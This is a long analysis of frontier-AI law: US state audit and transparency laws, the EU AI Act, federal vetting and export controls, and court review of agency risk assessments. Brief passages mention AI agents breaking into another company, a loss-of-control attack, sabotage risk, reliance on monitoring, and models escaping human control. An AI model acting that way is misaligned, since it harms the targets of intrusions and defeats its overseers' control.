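In November 2025, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* argued that SB 53 lacked the RAISE Act's ban on unreasonable risk, a ban that would give the public recourse against companies that failed to protect it. The group also wanted federal agencies to be able to set and enforce standards for companies. Four months later, the amendment had removed the ban from New York's law, and none of the three state laws now offers that recourse.

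### Auditors in Illinois and California

Illinois kept California's basic design and added independent audits. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, made Illinois the first state to require such audits of frontier developers. The law, formally the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires large developers to hire an auditor every year from January 2028. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The auditor must get access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents, but the developer can insist that the auditor read them on the developer's premises and take no copies.

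The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the section of the act on frameworks and transparency. The act does not require the auditor to decide whether a model is safe, so a developer with weak thresholds could pass the audit by applying them faithfully.

However, the same section also bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If a developer calls a risk low, an auditor who takes the wording seriously may have to check whether the test results support that claim, and a finding that they do not would be useful evidence in an enforcement suit. Auditors may well avoid this and check only that the right documents exist. The act leaves them considerable room to do this, because it refers to "generally accepted auditing standards" without specifying any for catastrophic AI risk.

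An unfavorable audit does not itself trigger a penalty. The Attorney General can sue a developer for failing to hire an auditor or for failing to follow its own framework, but would have to prove the second breach in court. The developer may also redact the report it sends to the state. It must keep an unredacted copy while the model is deployed and for five years afterward. The Attorney General could seek that copy during a lawsuit, but may have to decide whether to sue without having read it.

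The duty to publish a framework does not start until 2028, but the duty to publish a transparency report, which must summarise assessments made under that framework, has no such delay. This gap may matter little in 2027 for most of the companies concerned, because California's law already requires them to have a framework.

California's SB 813 and AB 1405, which Governor Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, do not oblige AI developers to undergo audits or independent assessments. *California enacts AI bills setting new standards for third-party audits* (MLex, 2026) describes the two laws' standards for such reviews as the first in the nation. According to CIO Dive, AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity.

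GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the final text of the first bill. By January 2028, California's Government Operations Agency must set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations" (auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risk) and procedures for suspending or removing them. The agency does not endorse any model, and developers need not hire a designated auditor. The law does not require anyone to assess a model, though *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, presents it as California taking the lead on assessing AI's risks. An auditor that lost its designation could presumably challenge the agency in court, but the case would concern the auditor's competence or independence.

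Under SB 813, an audit that followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case in a lawsuit over harm from an AI system. A developer could show the audit to a jury as evidence that it took care, and the injured person could still win by showing that the auditor missed something. If a clean audit had been enough to defeat the claim, a private auditor's opinion would have replaced the court's.

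### The EU's AI Act

The European Union has the only regulator in this group with broad powers to investigate a model's risks. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American states' threshold. Article 55 requires the developer of such a model to evaluate it using state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, and to "assess and mitigate" systemic risks at Union level. The developer must also report serious incidents and protect the model from theft and tampering.

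Unlike the state laws, Article 55 requires developers to mitigate risks. A European developer that found a grave danger and described it accurately, but did nothing about it, would be in breach. The article does not specify how much mitigation is enough, so a dispute could easily depend on whether the remaining risk was acceptable.

The Commission can gather its own evidence. It can demand documents and information under Article 91. If the documents are insufficient, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so under Article 92. It can request access to the model through programming interfaces and, where appropriate, to the source code. The Commission can request safeguards under Article 93 if an evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern, and it can also request that the developer restrict, withdraw or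 recall the model. It can fine a developer that does not comply with these requests under Article 101. A company with worldwide turnover of €10 billion would face a maximum fine of €300 million.

Most large developers will try to show compliance through the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which independent experts drafted and the Commission endorsed as adequate in August 2025. The code is voluntary, but a developer that does not sign it has to show the Commission another adequate way of complying with the law. In 2025, Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

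Under that chapter, a developer gives the Commission's AI Office a report on a model before putting it on the European market. The developer sets and justifies its own criteria for acceptable risk, and commits to proceed only if the risks meet them. The AI Office does not approve the release, but it can criticise the reasoning in the report. If the Commission later acts on that criticism, the developer can challenge its decision in the EU courts. The courts have unlimited jurisdiction over fines, so they can cancel, reduce or increase them.

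The duties have applied to new models since August 2025, but the Commission has been able to fine their developers only since 2 August 2026. By early December it had held that power for four months, which is little time to complete an investigation and impose a fine, and even less for a court to then rule on it. Therefore, we can only infer how closely EU judges would examine the Commission's view of a model from how they have treated older risks.

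### Federal vetting and the export-control order

The US federal government has used its powers over releases in a much less orderly way. Executive Order 14409 directed a group led by the National Security Agency to develop a framework under which developers give the government access to models for up to 30 days before release. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, objected that nobody had defined when the 30 days began or what would happen when they ended. She found no published criteria for choosing the roughly 100 organisations with access, and called for written reasons and a right of appeal to another government authority.

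Participation is formally voluntary, but events that summer cast doubt on whether it is voluntary in practice. After Anthropic widened access to its Fable and Mythos models, the government invoked export controls to keep foreign nationals from using them, even those living in the United States. American export law generally treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* (Londoño, 2026) reports that Anthropic found it could comply with the order only by shutting the models down for everyone. De Mooy puts the shutdown at nineteen days. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 also had a restricted two-week rollout.

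Londoño, who writes for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls the result a "licensing system in disguise" and argues that it is worse than the formal drug approvals he also dislikes. He takes the episode as a sign that companies that refuse the voluntary tests will face retaliation. But he also reports Anthropic's claim that it had tested the model with officials and received assurances that the model was safe. If that is true, cooperating did not protect the company, which does not fit his reading well.

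His argument about the lack of stated reasons is stronger. The government relied on verbal evidence, he writes, and Anthropic had to negotiate privately to get the controls lifted. A judge reviewing the Fable case would have had little written material to examine. A formal licensing agency would normally have to explain a refusal in writing, which a court could then review. A drug company, for example, can appeal to a federal court if the Food and Drug Administration turns it down.

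Export-control law creates a further obstacle. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main statute on exports of commercial technology with military uses, exempts most government action under it from the judicial review provisions of the Administrative Procedure Act. If the order was issued under that statute, as seems likely from its reported terms, Anthropic could not have asked a court to strike it down as arbitrary and capricious. An order under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which presidents have also used to restrict exports, might be open to ordinary review because that act has no equivalent exemption.

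A company can still make narrower claims, arguing that an export order violates the Constitution or that officials plainly exceeded their powers. Federal Express made the second argument against the Commerce Department's reading of the 2018 act. In *Federal Express v. Department of Commerce* (2022), the federal appeals court in Washington heard the claim but rejected it because the company could not show, as it had to, that the department had obviously overstepped its authority. Under that test, a judge would barely consider whether Fable was dangerous. The act requires a hearing before the government imposes a civil penalty, so a company could get one by defying an order, but wilful violations are crimes. The most forceful government decision yet about a frontier model was therefore probably one of the hardest to challenge.

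The White House accord on external auditors is not binding on its own, so a company would not break a law merely by failing to hire an auditor. But state law could give the accord some force. If a company announced that an independent auditor had approved its controls when none had, California's Attorney General could argue that the company had made a misleading statement about its management of catastrophic risk.

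### Federal pre-emption

Congress could override all of these state duties. Federal law pre-empts state law when Congress expressly says so or when the two conflict. As of early December 2026, no federal statute is known to have pre-empted the frontier AI laws. The Carnegie report, published in November, treats SB 53 as a law in effect whose details California is still settling.

In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so the task force must persuade a judge that a law is unconstitutional or conflicts with federal law. Developers can also sue, for example by arguing that compulsory risk reports violate their free-speech rights.

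Several bills are before Congress. De Mooy describes the proposed Great American Artificial Intelligence Act as combining transparency duties, independent audits and security testing. *The FRONTIER Act*, from Rep. Trahan's office, borrows California's categories of critical safety incident but does not require a loss of control to cause death or bodily injury, so it could cover an episode like the Hugging Face attack. A federal law could reduce the courts' role if it replaced the state duties with weaker ones, or expand it if it made a federal agency decide whether an assessment was adequate, since those decisions would ordinarily be open to judicial review.

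The states have prepared for a federal law that sets standards but leaves state laws in place. California and New York can let developers meet their incident-reporting rules by following an equivalent federal standard. Illinois lets a developer satisfy its whole act that way, but only if the federal standard also requires independent audits of risk assessments and incident reporting.

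## American court decisions on government risk assessments

If Congress required a federal agency to decide whether a developer's risk assessment was adequate, judges would have more than fifty years of precedent on how to review its decisions. The precedents concern nuclear waste, pesticides, leaded petrol and other hazards that agencies had to assess before anyone fully understood them. The statute mainly determined whether a court tested an agency's conclusion or only the work behind it. Some statutes require a study and leave the decision to the agency. Others set a safety standard or forbid sale without approval, so a court has to consider whether the evidence meets the standard.

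### State Farm and Loper Bright

The usual test for an agency's reasoning comes from *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). In 1981 the federal traffic safety agency cancelled a rule requiring new cars to have airbags or automatic seat belts. Carmakers planned to install detachable automatic belts, and the agency doubted that people would leave them attached. Insurance companies sued, and the Supreme Court found the cancellation arbitrary. All nine justices faulted the agency for never considering a rule that required airbags alone. Five also thought the agency had dismissed the benefits of the belts too quickly.

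Under *State Farm*, an agency's decision is arbitrary if the agency relied on factors Congress did not intend it to consider, ignored an important aspect of the problem, or gave an explanation that runs counter to the evidence. A decision is also arbitrary if it is too implausible to be explained by expertise or a difference of opinion. A court may not substitute its judgement for the agency's.

Lawyers call this hard-look review, which refers both to the agency's duty to take a hard look at the problem and to the judge's hard look at whether it did. Some statutes instead require "substantial evidence", meaning evidence that a reasonable person could accept as adequate. Judges disagree about whether this test is any stricter.

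In *Loper Bright* (2024), fishing companies objected to paying for government observers on their boats. The Supreme Court ended *Chevron* deference, holding that judges must use their own judgement to decide what a statute means, although they may find an agency's reading persuasive. It recognised that Congress sometimes gives an agency discretion, for example by using a word like "appropriate" or "reasonable". In those cases, the judge decides how far the discretion extends and checks that the agency reasoned properly within it.

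Suppose a federal law prohibited the release of any model that posed an "unreasonable risk". A judge would decide for herself whether "unreasonable" allows the agency to weigh a model's benefits against its dangers, but she would defer to a rational finding that a model's virology scores show it could help a novice make a pathogen. If the agency decided that a one-in-a-million annual chance of mass deaths was reasonable, that could be a question of law or an exercise of discretion, and *Loper Bright* does not settle which. Congress could avoid the problem by stating that the agency sets the acceptable probability.

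### NEPA, which requires a study but no particular outcome

The National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 (NEPA) requires a federal agency to prepare an environmental impact statement before any major action that would significantly affect the environment. Its first important test was *Calvert Cliffs' Coordinating Committee v. Atomic Energy Commission* (1971), which arose from a nuclear plant on Chesapeake Bay. Under the commission's rules, an environmental report accompanied each licence application, but the hearing board could ignore it unless somebody raised an objection. Opponents argued that this reduced the new law to paperwork. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington that hears many cases against agencies, agreed and made the commission revise its rules. It held that agencies must consider environmental issues at every important stage of a decision. It also suggested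 that a court could overturn a decision that clearly gave the environment too little weight, an idea the Supreme Court rejected over the next two decades.

*Vermont Yankee* (1978) involved the Atomic Energy Commission's table of standard values for the environmental effects of producing nuclear fuel and disposing of the waste. The section on waste rested largely on a statement of about twenty pages by one official, whom opponents had no chance to cross-examine. The D.C. Circuit overturned that part of the table. The Supreme Court read the ruling as a demand for better procedures and unanimously reversed it. It held that, except in very rare circumstances, judges may not make an agency follow more procedures than the law requires. It also described the mandate that the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) gives agencies as "essentially procedural".

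*Strycker's Bay Neighborhood Council v. Karlen* (1980) concerned a plan for low-income housing in Manhattan. The federal housing department had studied other sites and rejected them because moving the project would have delayed it by at least two years. An appeals court thought the department had given too much weight to delay and too little to the concentration of poor households in one area. The Supreme Court reversed without hearing oral argument, holding that NEPA required the department only to consider the environmental consequences, which it had done.

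The nuclear waste table came before the Supreme Court again in *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. NRDC* (1983). The table now included the assumption that a sealed underground repository would never release any radiation. Opponents argued that this prevented licensing boards from considering the chance that the assumption was wrong. The Court upheld the table because the commission had openly discussed the uncertainty, used the assumption for a limited purpose, and overstated some other releases. The Court said that judges must generally be at their most deferential when an agency makes predictions "at the frontiers of science". The justices decided *State Farm* eighteen days later, so they evidently thought courts could defer to an agency's predictions and still require it to explain itself. A government lawyer defending an agency's approval of a frontier model would probably cite *Baltimore Gas*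 first.

*Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989) shows how little NEPA controls an agency's final decision. The Forest Service had approved a ski resort in Washington state after a study predicted the loss of 15% of a herd of mule deer. State officials thought the loss could reach 50%. An appeals court required a complete plan for reducing the harm and an analysis of the worst case, since the effects were uncertain. The Supreme Court held that NEPA requires neither. It wrote that NEPA "merely prohibits uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action." Under NEPA, the Forest Service could have approved the resort even if it expected the entire herd to be lost, as long as it had studied and disclosed the harm.

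By then, a White House council had replaced its rule on worst-case analysis with one more relevant to AI. The new rule required agencies to discuss catastrophic consequences even when their probability was low, provided the analysis had credible scientific support. The council withdrew all its NEPA regulations in 2025.

That May, the Supreme Court told lower courts to defer even more to agencies. The Surface Transportation Board had approved a new 88-mile railway in the Uinta Basin, an oil-producing area of Utah. According to Environmental Law Reporter's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado*, environmental groups and a Colorado county argued that the Board had failed to take a hard look at the railway's effects, including the extra oil drilling it would encourage and the refining at the other end. The D.C. Circuit agreed, but the Supreme Court reversed 8–0. SCOTUSblog's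 *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado* reports that the Court reversed because the lower court had not deferred enough and because NEPA did not require the Board to study projects separate from the railway in time or place.

In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that courts should not "micromanage" an agency's choices within "a broad zone of reasonableness", in passages quoted by the American College of Environmental Lawyers. Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Issues “Course-Correcting” NEPA Decision* interprets the ruling as reaffirming earlier cases, but Columbia Law School's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition* (2025) says the Court may have clarified the standard of review, modified it or announced a new one. The outcome was unsurprising. The Cato Institute's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*,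 which welcomes the decision, says the Supreme Court has never ruled in favour of a NEPA challenge.

The reason courts defer to agencies under NEPA matters more for AI than the challengers' repeated losses do. Jones Day's *US Supreme Court Instructs Courts To Provide Substantial Deference To Agencies* points out that NEPA, unlike the Clean Air Act, sets no limit on environmental harm. A judge who blocked the ski resort to protect the deer would therefore have had to invent one.

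### Unlikely disasters at nuclear plants

Even under NEPA, an agency can lose if it leaves out part of the risk. In 2010 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which had taken over nuclear plant licensing, updated its general findings on spent fuel. It concluded that a permanent repository would be available "when necessary", and that plants could safely store the fuel for at least sixty years after their licences expired, up from thirty. Four states, a Native American community and several environmental groups sued. In *State of New York v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Chief Judge Sentelle (2012) ruled for them on both findings.

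The court found that the commission had not considered what would happen if a permanent repository for spent nuclear fuel were never built. The government had recently abandoned twenty years of work at Yucca Mountain and had no other site planned. The commission's "reasonable assurance" that a repository would exist did not mean that the chance of failure was negligible. The commission therefore had to study the effects of storing the fuel at the plants permanently.

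The storage finding depended on two hazards, leaks from the cooling pools and fires. The commission had argued that past leaks did little harm to health in the near term. Sentelle answered that this was very weak evidence about thirty more years of storage, because the earlier leaks might have been harmless only because of local conditions or luck. The commission also relied on its own inspections. In Sentelle's view, this amounted to claiming that leaks would not occur because the agency was "on duty".

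The commission had studied fires more thoroughly and found them extremely unlikely, but it had not examined what a fire would do. Sentelle held that an agency must generally consider both the probability of a harm and its consequences, and may leave out the consequences only if the probability is effectively zero.

The calculation Sentelle had in mind multiplies the probability of a harm by its consequences. In a hypothetical case, a fire has a one-in-a-million chance of happening each year. The expected toll is 0.01 deaths a year if the fire would kill 10,000 people, and 0.00001 if it would kill ten. Finding that a fire is "extremely unlikely" is therefore not enough, because the commission must also consider how much harm it would do. Sentelle did not say how large a risk was acceptable, and he promised the commission considerable deference once it had weighed probability against consequences.

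The court vacated the findings and sent them back to the commission, which then prepared a full impact statement. The states and environmental groups sued again, arguing that the commission had miscalculated the effects and relied on unreasonable assumptions, but the commission won in the D.C. Circuit's *State of New York v. NRC* (2016). Forcing the commission to fill the gap in its analysis gave the public an account of consequences it had previously left out, but did not entitle the challengers to a different conclusion.

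A court might not make the 2012 ruling today. The commission could now cite *Seven County* to argue that judges should not micromanage its choice of how deeply to study a very unlikely fire. The states could reply that *Seven County* mainly concerned the effects of separate projects, while a fire in a storage pool is an effect of the storage the commission wanted to allow. The states' reading seems better, but relying on the 2012 case alone would be risky.

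### Statutes with a safety standard or an approval gate

Courts examined an agency's conclusion more closely when a statute specified what level of danger mattered. This closer review did not always favour safety. In the Benzene case, *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), the Supreme Court struck down a limit meant to protect workers. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had cut the permitted level of benzene in workplace air from ten parts per million to one. OSHA chose the lowest level that industry could feasibly achieve because benzene causes leukaemia and the agency assumed that no level of a carcinogen was safe.

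The oil industry argued that OSHA had never shown that benzene was dangerous at ten parts per million. Five justices voted to set aside OSHA's new limit of one part per million, but they did not agree on a single reason. Four of them read the statute as requiring OSHA to prove a "significant risk" before it acted. They suggested that a one-in-a-billion chance of death from a glass of chlorinated water was clearly insignificant, while a reasonable person might well consider a one-in-a-thousand chance from breathing petrol fumes significant. They left OSHA largely free to decide where between those extremes a risk became significant, and they did not require scientific certainty. In 1987 OSHA adopted the one-part limit again, this time with numerical estimates of the risk.

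In *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991), the court examined the substance of the agency's assessment more closely. After ten years of work, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had banned almost all products containing asbestos. The Toxic Substances Control Act allowed it to regulate an "unreasonable risk", but required it to choose the least burdensome measure that gave adequate protection. EPA estimated that the ban would save 202 lives, or 148 if it discounted future benefits, at a cost of $450–800 million. Manufacturers argued that it had ignored cheaper options and the dangers of substitutes.

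The federal appeals court in New Orleans vacated most of EPA's asbestos ban. EPA had mainly compared a ban with doing nothing, although the statute required it to consider less burdensome measures, such as warning labels. The judges also calculated that banning asbestos pipe would cost $43–76 million for each life saved, and said that no reasonable reading of the statute supported spending on that scale. The first objection was based on the statute's text, but the second involved a view about what a life is worth, which makes this the clearest example in this group of judges weighing costs and benefits in the agency's place. In 2016 Congress removed the "least burdensome" requirement and told EPA to decide whether a risk was unreasonable without considering costs.

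In both cases the agency wanted to restrict something and companies sued to stop it. In the Ninth Circuit's glyphosate case, by contrast, EPA had concluded that glyphosate, the active ingredient in the weedkiller Roundup, was safe enough, and people exposed to it objected. A pesticide cannot be sold without an EPA registration, which works like a licence, and EPA may not register one that poses an unreasonable risk, taking costs and benefits into account. In 2020 EPA completed part of a periodic review of glyphosate and found no risks to human health.

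Judge Friedland (2022), in *NRDC v. USEPA*, described how EPA found that glyphosate was "not likely" to cause cancer. Its pesticide unit reached that conclusion early on. EPA's research office objected that the unit was departing from the agency's 2005 guidelines on cancer risk. EPA then consulted an outside panel of scientists, who also thought it had failed to follow the guidelines in several ways, though they were divided on whether the conclusion was right. EPA made very few changes in response.

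The judges decided the case on a contradiction in EPA's paper. EPA wrote that the evidence did not allow a conclusion about whether glyphosate was linked to non-Hodgkin's lymphoma, a cancer of the white blood cells. Yet it classified glyphosate as "not likely to be carcinogenic to humans", a category defined in its guidelines. The judges held that EPA could not treat an open question as support for that classification, and they did not have to decide whether glyphosate causes cancer.

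The court vacated EPA's health findings but not Roundup's registration, so the product stayed on the market. It left other parts of EPA's decision in force because vacating them would have removed new measures that protected wildlife. EPA had asked a year earlier to reconsider its ecological findings. The court also found that EPA had violated the Endangered Species Act, but it ordered no remedy because the statutory deadline for finishing the work was only months away. A successful challenge to a risk assessment can therefore change little in practice, at least at first.

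*FDA v. Wages and White Lion* (2025) concerned the Food and Drug Administration's refusal to authorize several flavoured liquids for e-cigarettes. The agency must keep a new tobacco product off the market unless the seller first shows that marketing it "would be appropriate for the protection of the public health" (Perry, Wesneski and Chapla, 2025, *Supreme Court Unanimously Holds that FDA’s Denial of Applications to Market Flavored*). The sellers complained that the agency had changed its requirements for evidence after they applied. According to Carlton Fields' *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments*, the agency had also declined to read their marketing plans, for the sake of "efficiency", after calling such plans "critical".

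An appeals court sided with the sellers of flavoured vapes, but the Supreme Court ruled 9–0 that it had been wrong to call the FDA's refusals arbitrary. The justices saw no reason why the agency could not extrapolate from existing data on flavours to the type of device at issue (quoted in Tobacco Control Laws, *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments, LLC, d/b/a Triton Distribution*). They also declined to consider a newer study because it was not in the agency's record. Justice Sonia Sotomayor added that the agency had reasonably given manufacturers some flexibility about what evidence to submit (Howe, 2025, *Court tosses out lower-court ruling against FDA in flavored vape dispute*). However, the Court told the appeals court to reconsider whether ignoring the sellers' marketing plans had been a harmless error (SCOTUSblog, *Food and Drug Administration v. Wages and White Lion Investments,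 LLC*).

The evidence was thin in both the Benzene and e-cigarette cases, and the side with the burden of proof lost each time. OSHA could not impose its limit because it had not shown that the existing level was dangerous. The e-liquid sellers could not enter the market because they had not shown that their products would benefit public health. Evidence about frontier models is also thin, so under a licensing law, who must prove what could matter more than the standard of review.

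The statute determines what question the court must answer, but the result also depends on how well the agency reasoned and how far the judges are willing to follow the science. *Baltimore Gas* and the 2012 nuclear waste case both applied NEPA, yet the commission won the first and lost the second. In the Benzene case, four justices dissented even though they were interpreting the same statute as the majority.

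### Bazelon and Leventhal on judges and science

Two judges on the D.C. Circuit, David Bazelon and Harold Leventhal, took opposite views on how closely judges should examine the science behind an agency's decision. Their best-known exchange came in a case about leaded petrol, *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976). The Clean Air Act allowed EPA to control a fuel additive whose emissions "will endanger the public health or welfare". EPA decided that lead from cars posed a significant risk, especially to city children, and ordered refiners to reduce it in stages over five years. The manufacturers argued that the statute required proof of actual harm, and that EPA could not count lead from food and paint when judging the danger of lead from petrol.

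In December 1974, two of the three judges who first heard the case overturned the rule. They thought EPA had to show that car emissions measurably increased lead in the body and that the increase caused a significant health hazard, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA*. Judge J. Skelly Wright dissented, complaining that his colleagues had substituted their judgement for the agency's (Environmental Law Reporter (1975)). The full court then reheard the case and upheld the rule five to four. Wright wrote the majority opinion, which held that a danger is something less than actual harm, so EPA could act before anyone proved an injury.

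The majority examined the science in detail. An experiment had suggested that a person who absorbed about 60 micrograms of lead a day would eventually reach EPA's warning level of 40 micrograms per 100 grams of blood. People absorbed 20 to 30 micrograms a day from food. EPA calculated that a man breathing 20 cubic metres of air a day, containing 5 micrograms of lead per cubic metre, would absorb another 30 micrograms if his lungs took up 30% of the lead (20 × 5 × 0.30). His daily total could then reach 60 micrograms. Parts of several large cities had 5 micrograms of lead per cubic metre of air.

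The manufacturers relied on a study of seven cities, which found no significant link between the lead in a city's air and the lead in its residents' blood. EPA responded that diets differ from city to city, and that within each metropolitan area people in the centre consistently had more lead in their blood than people in the suburbs. Another study found that blood lead averaged 23.1 micrograms in women living 3.7 metres from a major highway and about 17.5 in women living further away. Wright concluded that EPA's reading of the evidence was rational, without claiming that it was the only possible one.

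Bazelon agreed with the result but thought that substantive review by "technically illiterate judges" was dangerously unreliable. He wanted judges to make sure instead that the agency followed a process that exposed its reasoning to scientists and the public, who could find the mistakes. Leventhal replied that Congress had given agencies such broad powers on the understanding that courts would review how they used them. He concluded that judges had no right to give up substantive review, even though doing so would be easier, and that they had to learn enough of the technical background to tell whether a decision was rational.

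The D.C. Bar calls this "the debate of the decade" and notes that the Supreme Court rejected Bazelon's approach in *Vermont Yankee*. The ruling only stopped judges from inventing procedures. Congress can still require any procedure by statute, including cross-examination of the people who ran a test.

*Ethyl* gives Bazelon's view some support. Capable judges studied the same evidence and divided two to one against EPA, then five to four in its favour. Part of the disagreement was about the law, but a method that relies on judges learning the science should probably have led them to agree more about it. The asbestos case is stronger evidence against Leventhal's approach, because the court used its understanding of EPA's figures to impose its own view of how much should be spent on safety.

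The glyphosate case is the strongest evidence against Bazelon's position. EPA consulted its own research office and an outside panel, and both told it about problems with its method, but it changed almost nothing until a court examined its reasoning. A good process drew out the criticism, but only the prospect of substantive review gave EPA a reason to answer it properly. The 2012 nuclear waste ruling is also evidence against Bazelon's position, because Sentelle didn't need to know much about nuclear engineering to see that a prediction about future leaks can't rest only on past ones.

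Leventhal seems right about errors of this kind, which an attentive outsider can follow. Bazelon's warning is more persuasive when experts disagree about how to measure something. For example, a judge would have no good way to choose among METR's three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol.

### What carries over to a company's own assessment

A developer's risk assessment could easily repeat the mistakes that judges found in these agencies' reasoning. Anthropic's sabotage argument begins with experience of its earlier models, and Sentelle's question about past leaks applies to it. Those models may have been safe, or they may only have lacked the opportunity to do serious harm. An assessment that calls a catastrophe "very unlikely" without describing its consequences has the same gap as the commission's work on pool fires. A developer that relies on its monitoring should have evidence that the monitoring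 works, since the court did not accept that the commission being "on duty" was enough. The glyphosate ruling would apply to a developer that found its tests inconclusive and then reported that the model lacked a dangerous ability.

An expert witness could point out any of these errors in an enforcement suit, but they would not have the same legal effect as in a review of an agency's decision. *State Farm* applies to agencies because the Administrative Procedure Act forbids them to act arbitrarily, and no general American law forbids companies to reason badly. A court that faults an agency's reasoning can send the decision back for a better explanation. It can do that to a developer only if a claim is brought under some other law, such as the ban on misleading statements in California's SB 53.

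The deference in *Baltimore Gas* doesn't extend to companies either, since no legislature has made OpenAI or Anthropic responsible for such predictions. Unlike the justices in the e-cigarette case, the court wouldn't have to disregard newer studies. Each side could introduce evidence that appeared after the release, although earlier evidence would be more useful for showing what the company should have known.

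SB 53 resembles NEPA in that it requires a company to describe its assessment but sets no limit on the danger. *Robertson* suggests that a developer could publish an accurate summary saying that its model posed a grave risk, release the model anyway, and comply with the law, provided that its framework allowed the release. The "unreasonable risk" bans in SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act were closer to the pesticide statute. But EPA makes the first judgement about a pesticide and a court reviews it, whereas under the bans a judge would have had to decide without an agency's findings to defer to.

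California's SB 53 is stricter in one respect than the law applied in the glyphosate case. The judges held EPA to its guidelines because EPA claimed to be following them, but an agency can usually depart from its guidance if it explains why. SB 53 requires a developer to comply with its published framework, and an explanation does not excuse a breach. How much this duty constrains a developer depends on the framework's wording. The judges could see that the evidence did not fit "not likely to be carcinogenic" because EPA's guidelines defined the phrase, whereas few frameworks define "meaningful uplift". A developer can also rewrite its framework before it releases the next model.

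In the lawsuits over Roundup, juries did not have to defer to EPA's view that the product's active ingredient, glyphosate, was unlikely to cause cancer. Tens of thousands of people with non-Hodgkin's lymphoma sued the manufacturer, Monsanto, which lost the first three cases to go to trial. The juries heard experts from both sides and reached their own conclusions about the risk. Unlike a challenge to a pre-deployment assessment, however, these cases involved plaintiffs who were already ill and a weedkiller that had been on sale for more than forty years.

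## European and British court decisions on scientific risk assessments

The European Commission has powers over frontier models that no American agency has, so the EU courts in Luxembourg may be the first to review a public body's view of a developer's risk assessment. A developer would sue in the General Court, which was called the Court of First Instance until 2009. Either side could then appeal to the Court of Justice, but only on points of law.

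EU courts usually review complex technical judgements for manifest error of assessment. Judges annul a decision only if the public body made a clear error, misused its powers or plainly exceeded its discretion. But the courts also require the body to have done its work properly, and public bodies have lost important cases for failing to do so.

### The duty to examine the evidence

Between 1979 and 1981, the Technical University of Munich imported a Japanese electron microscope for research in chemistry, biology and geology. Such instruments were exempt from customs duty unless a manufacturer in the European Community made an equivalent. German customs first admitted the microscope duty-free but in 1982 demanded DM 31,110. The university objected, and customs referred the question to the Commission, which decided in 1983 that a Philips microscope was equivalent. Customs then refused the exemption,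 and the university sued. Germany's Federal Finance Court doubted that judges should look only for manifest errors in such a case and asked the Court of Justice whether the Commission's decision was valid.

In *Technische Universität München v Hauptzollamt München-Mitte* (1991), the European Court of Justice accepted that the Commission needed discretion over technical questions, but required it to examine all the relevant aspects of the case carefully and impartially, hear the university and give adequate reasons. The Commission had done none of these things. It always followed its expert group because it had no other source of information, yet nothing showed that the group knew the university's fields or had consulted anyone who did. The university had no opportunity to comment, and the Commission had copied its reasons from an earlier decision. The Court declared the Commission's decision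 invalid without saying whether the two microscopes at issue were equivalent.

The Commission could make the same mistakes with a frontier model. If it judged biological risk on the advice of machine-learning researchers alone, the developer could object that none of the advisers knew virology. Copying the reasons from a decision about the previous model would also be risky.

### Acting before the danger is proven

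*Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002) concerned antibiotics that farmers added to feed to make healthy animals grow faster. Many scientists feared that bacteria would become resistant in the animals and spread to people, but nobody had proved that the products at issue caused this. In December 1998 the Council, which represents the member states' governments, banned four of these antibiotics, including virginiamycin, which only Pfizer made. The EU's scientific committee had found too little evidence of a risk and had not advised a ban.

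Pfizer argued that the Council had banned antibiotic additives in pursuit of "zero risk" for political reasons, but the Court of First Instance upheld the ban. Its press release, which Times Higher Education reprinted as *Applying precautionary principle to veterinary pharmaceuticals, CFI upholds ban on antibiotic additives* (2002), explains the precautionary principle. A public body may act before a danger is proved to be real or serious, but not on conjecture. It must first obtain as thorough a scientific assessment as the urgency allows. Scientists estimate the risk, and the politically responsible body then decides how much risk is acceptable. That body can reject its scientists' conclusion only if it has carefully examined their reasoning.

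In a parallel case, the court upheld the ban on bacitracin zinc even though the committee had given no opinion on that product. The Council could rely on what scientists knew about other antibiotics in the same class. By analogy, the Commission might restrict a new model based partly on evidence about similar ones.

No court has applied the precautionary principle to AI. The EU treaties mention it under environmental policy, and judges have extended it to health. If the principle applies to AI, a cyber risk should count as more than conjecture, since OpenAI's agents have already broken into another company. The Commission would find it harder to defend a claim that a model might someday escape human control altogether, because it would have to show present evidence for it.

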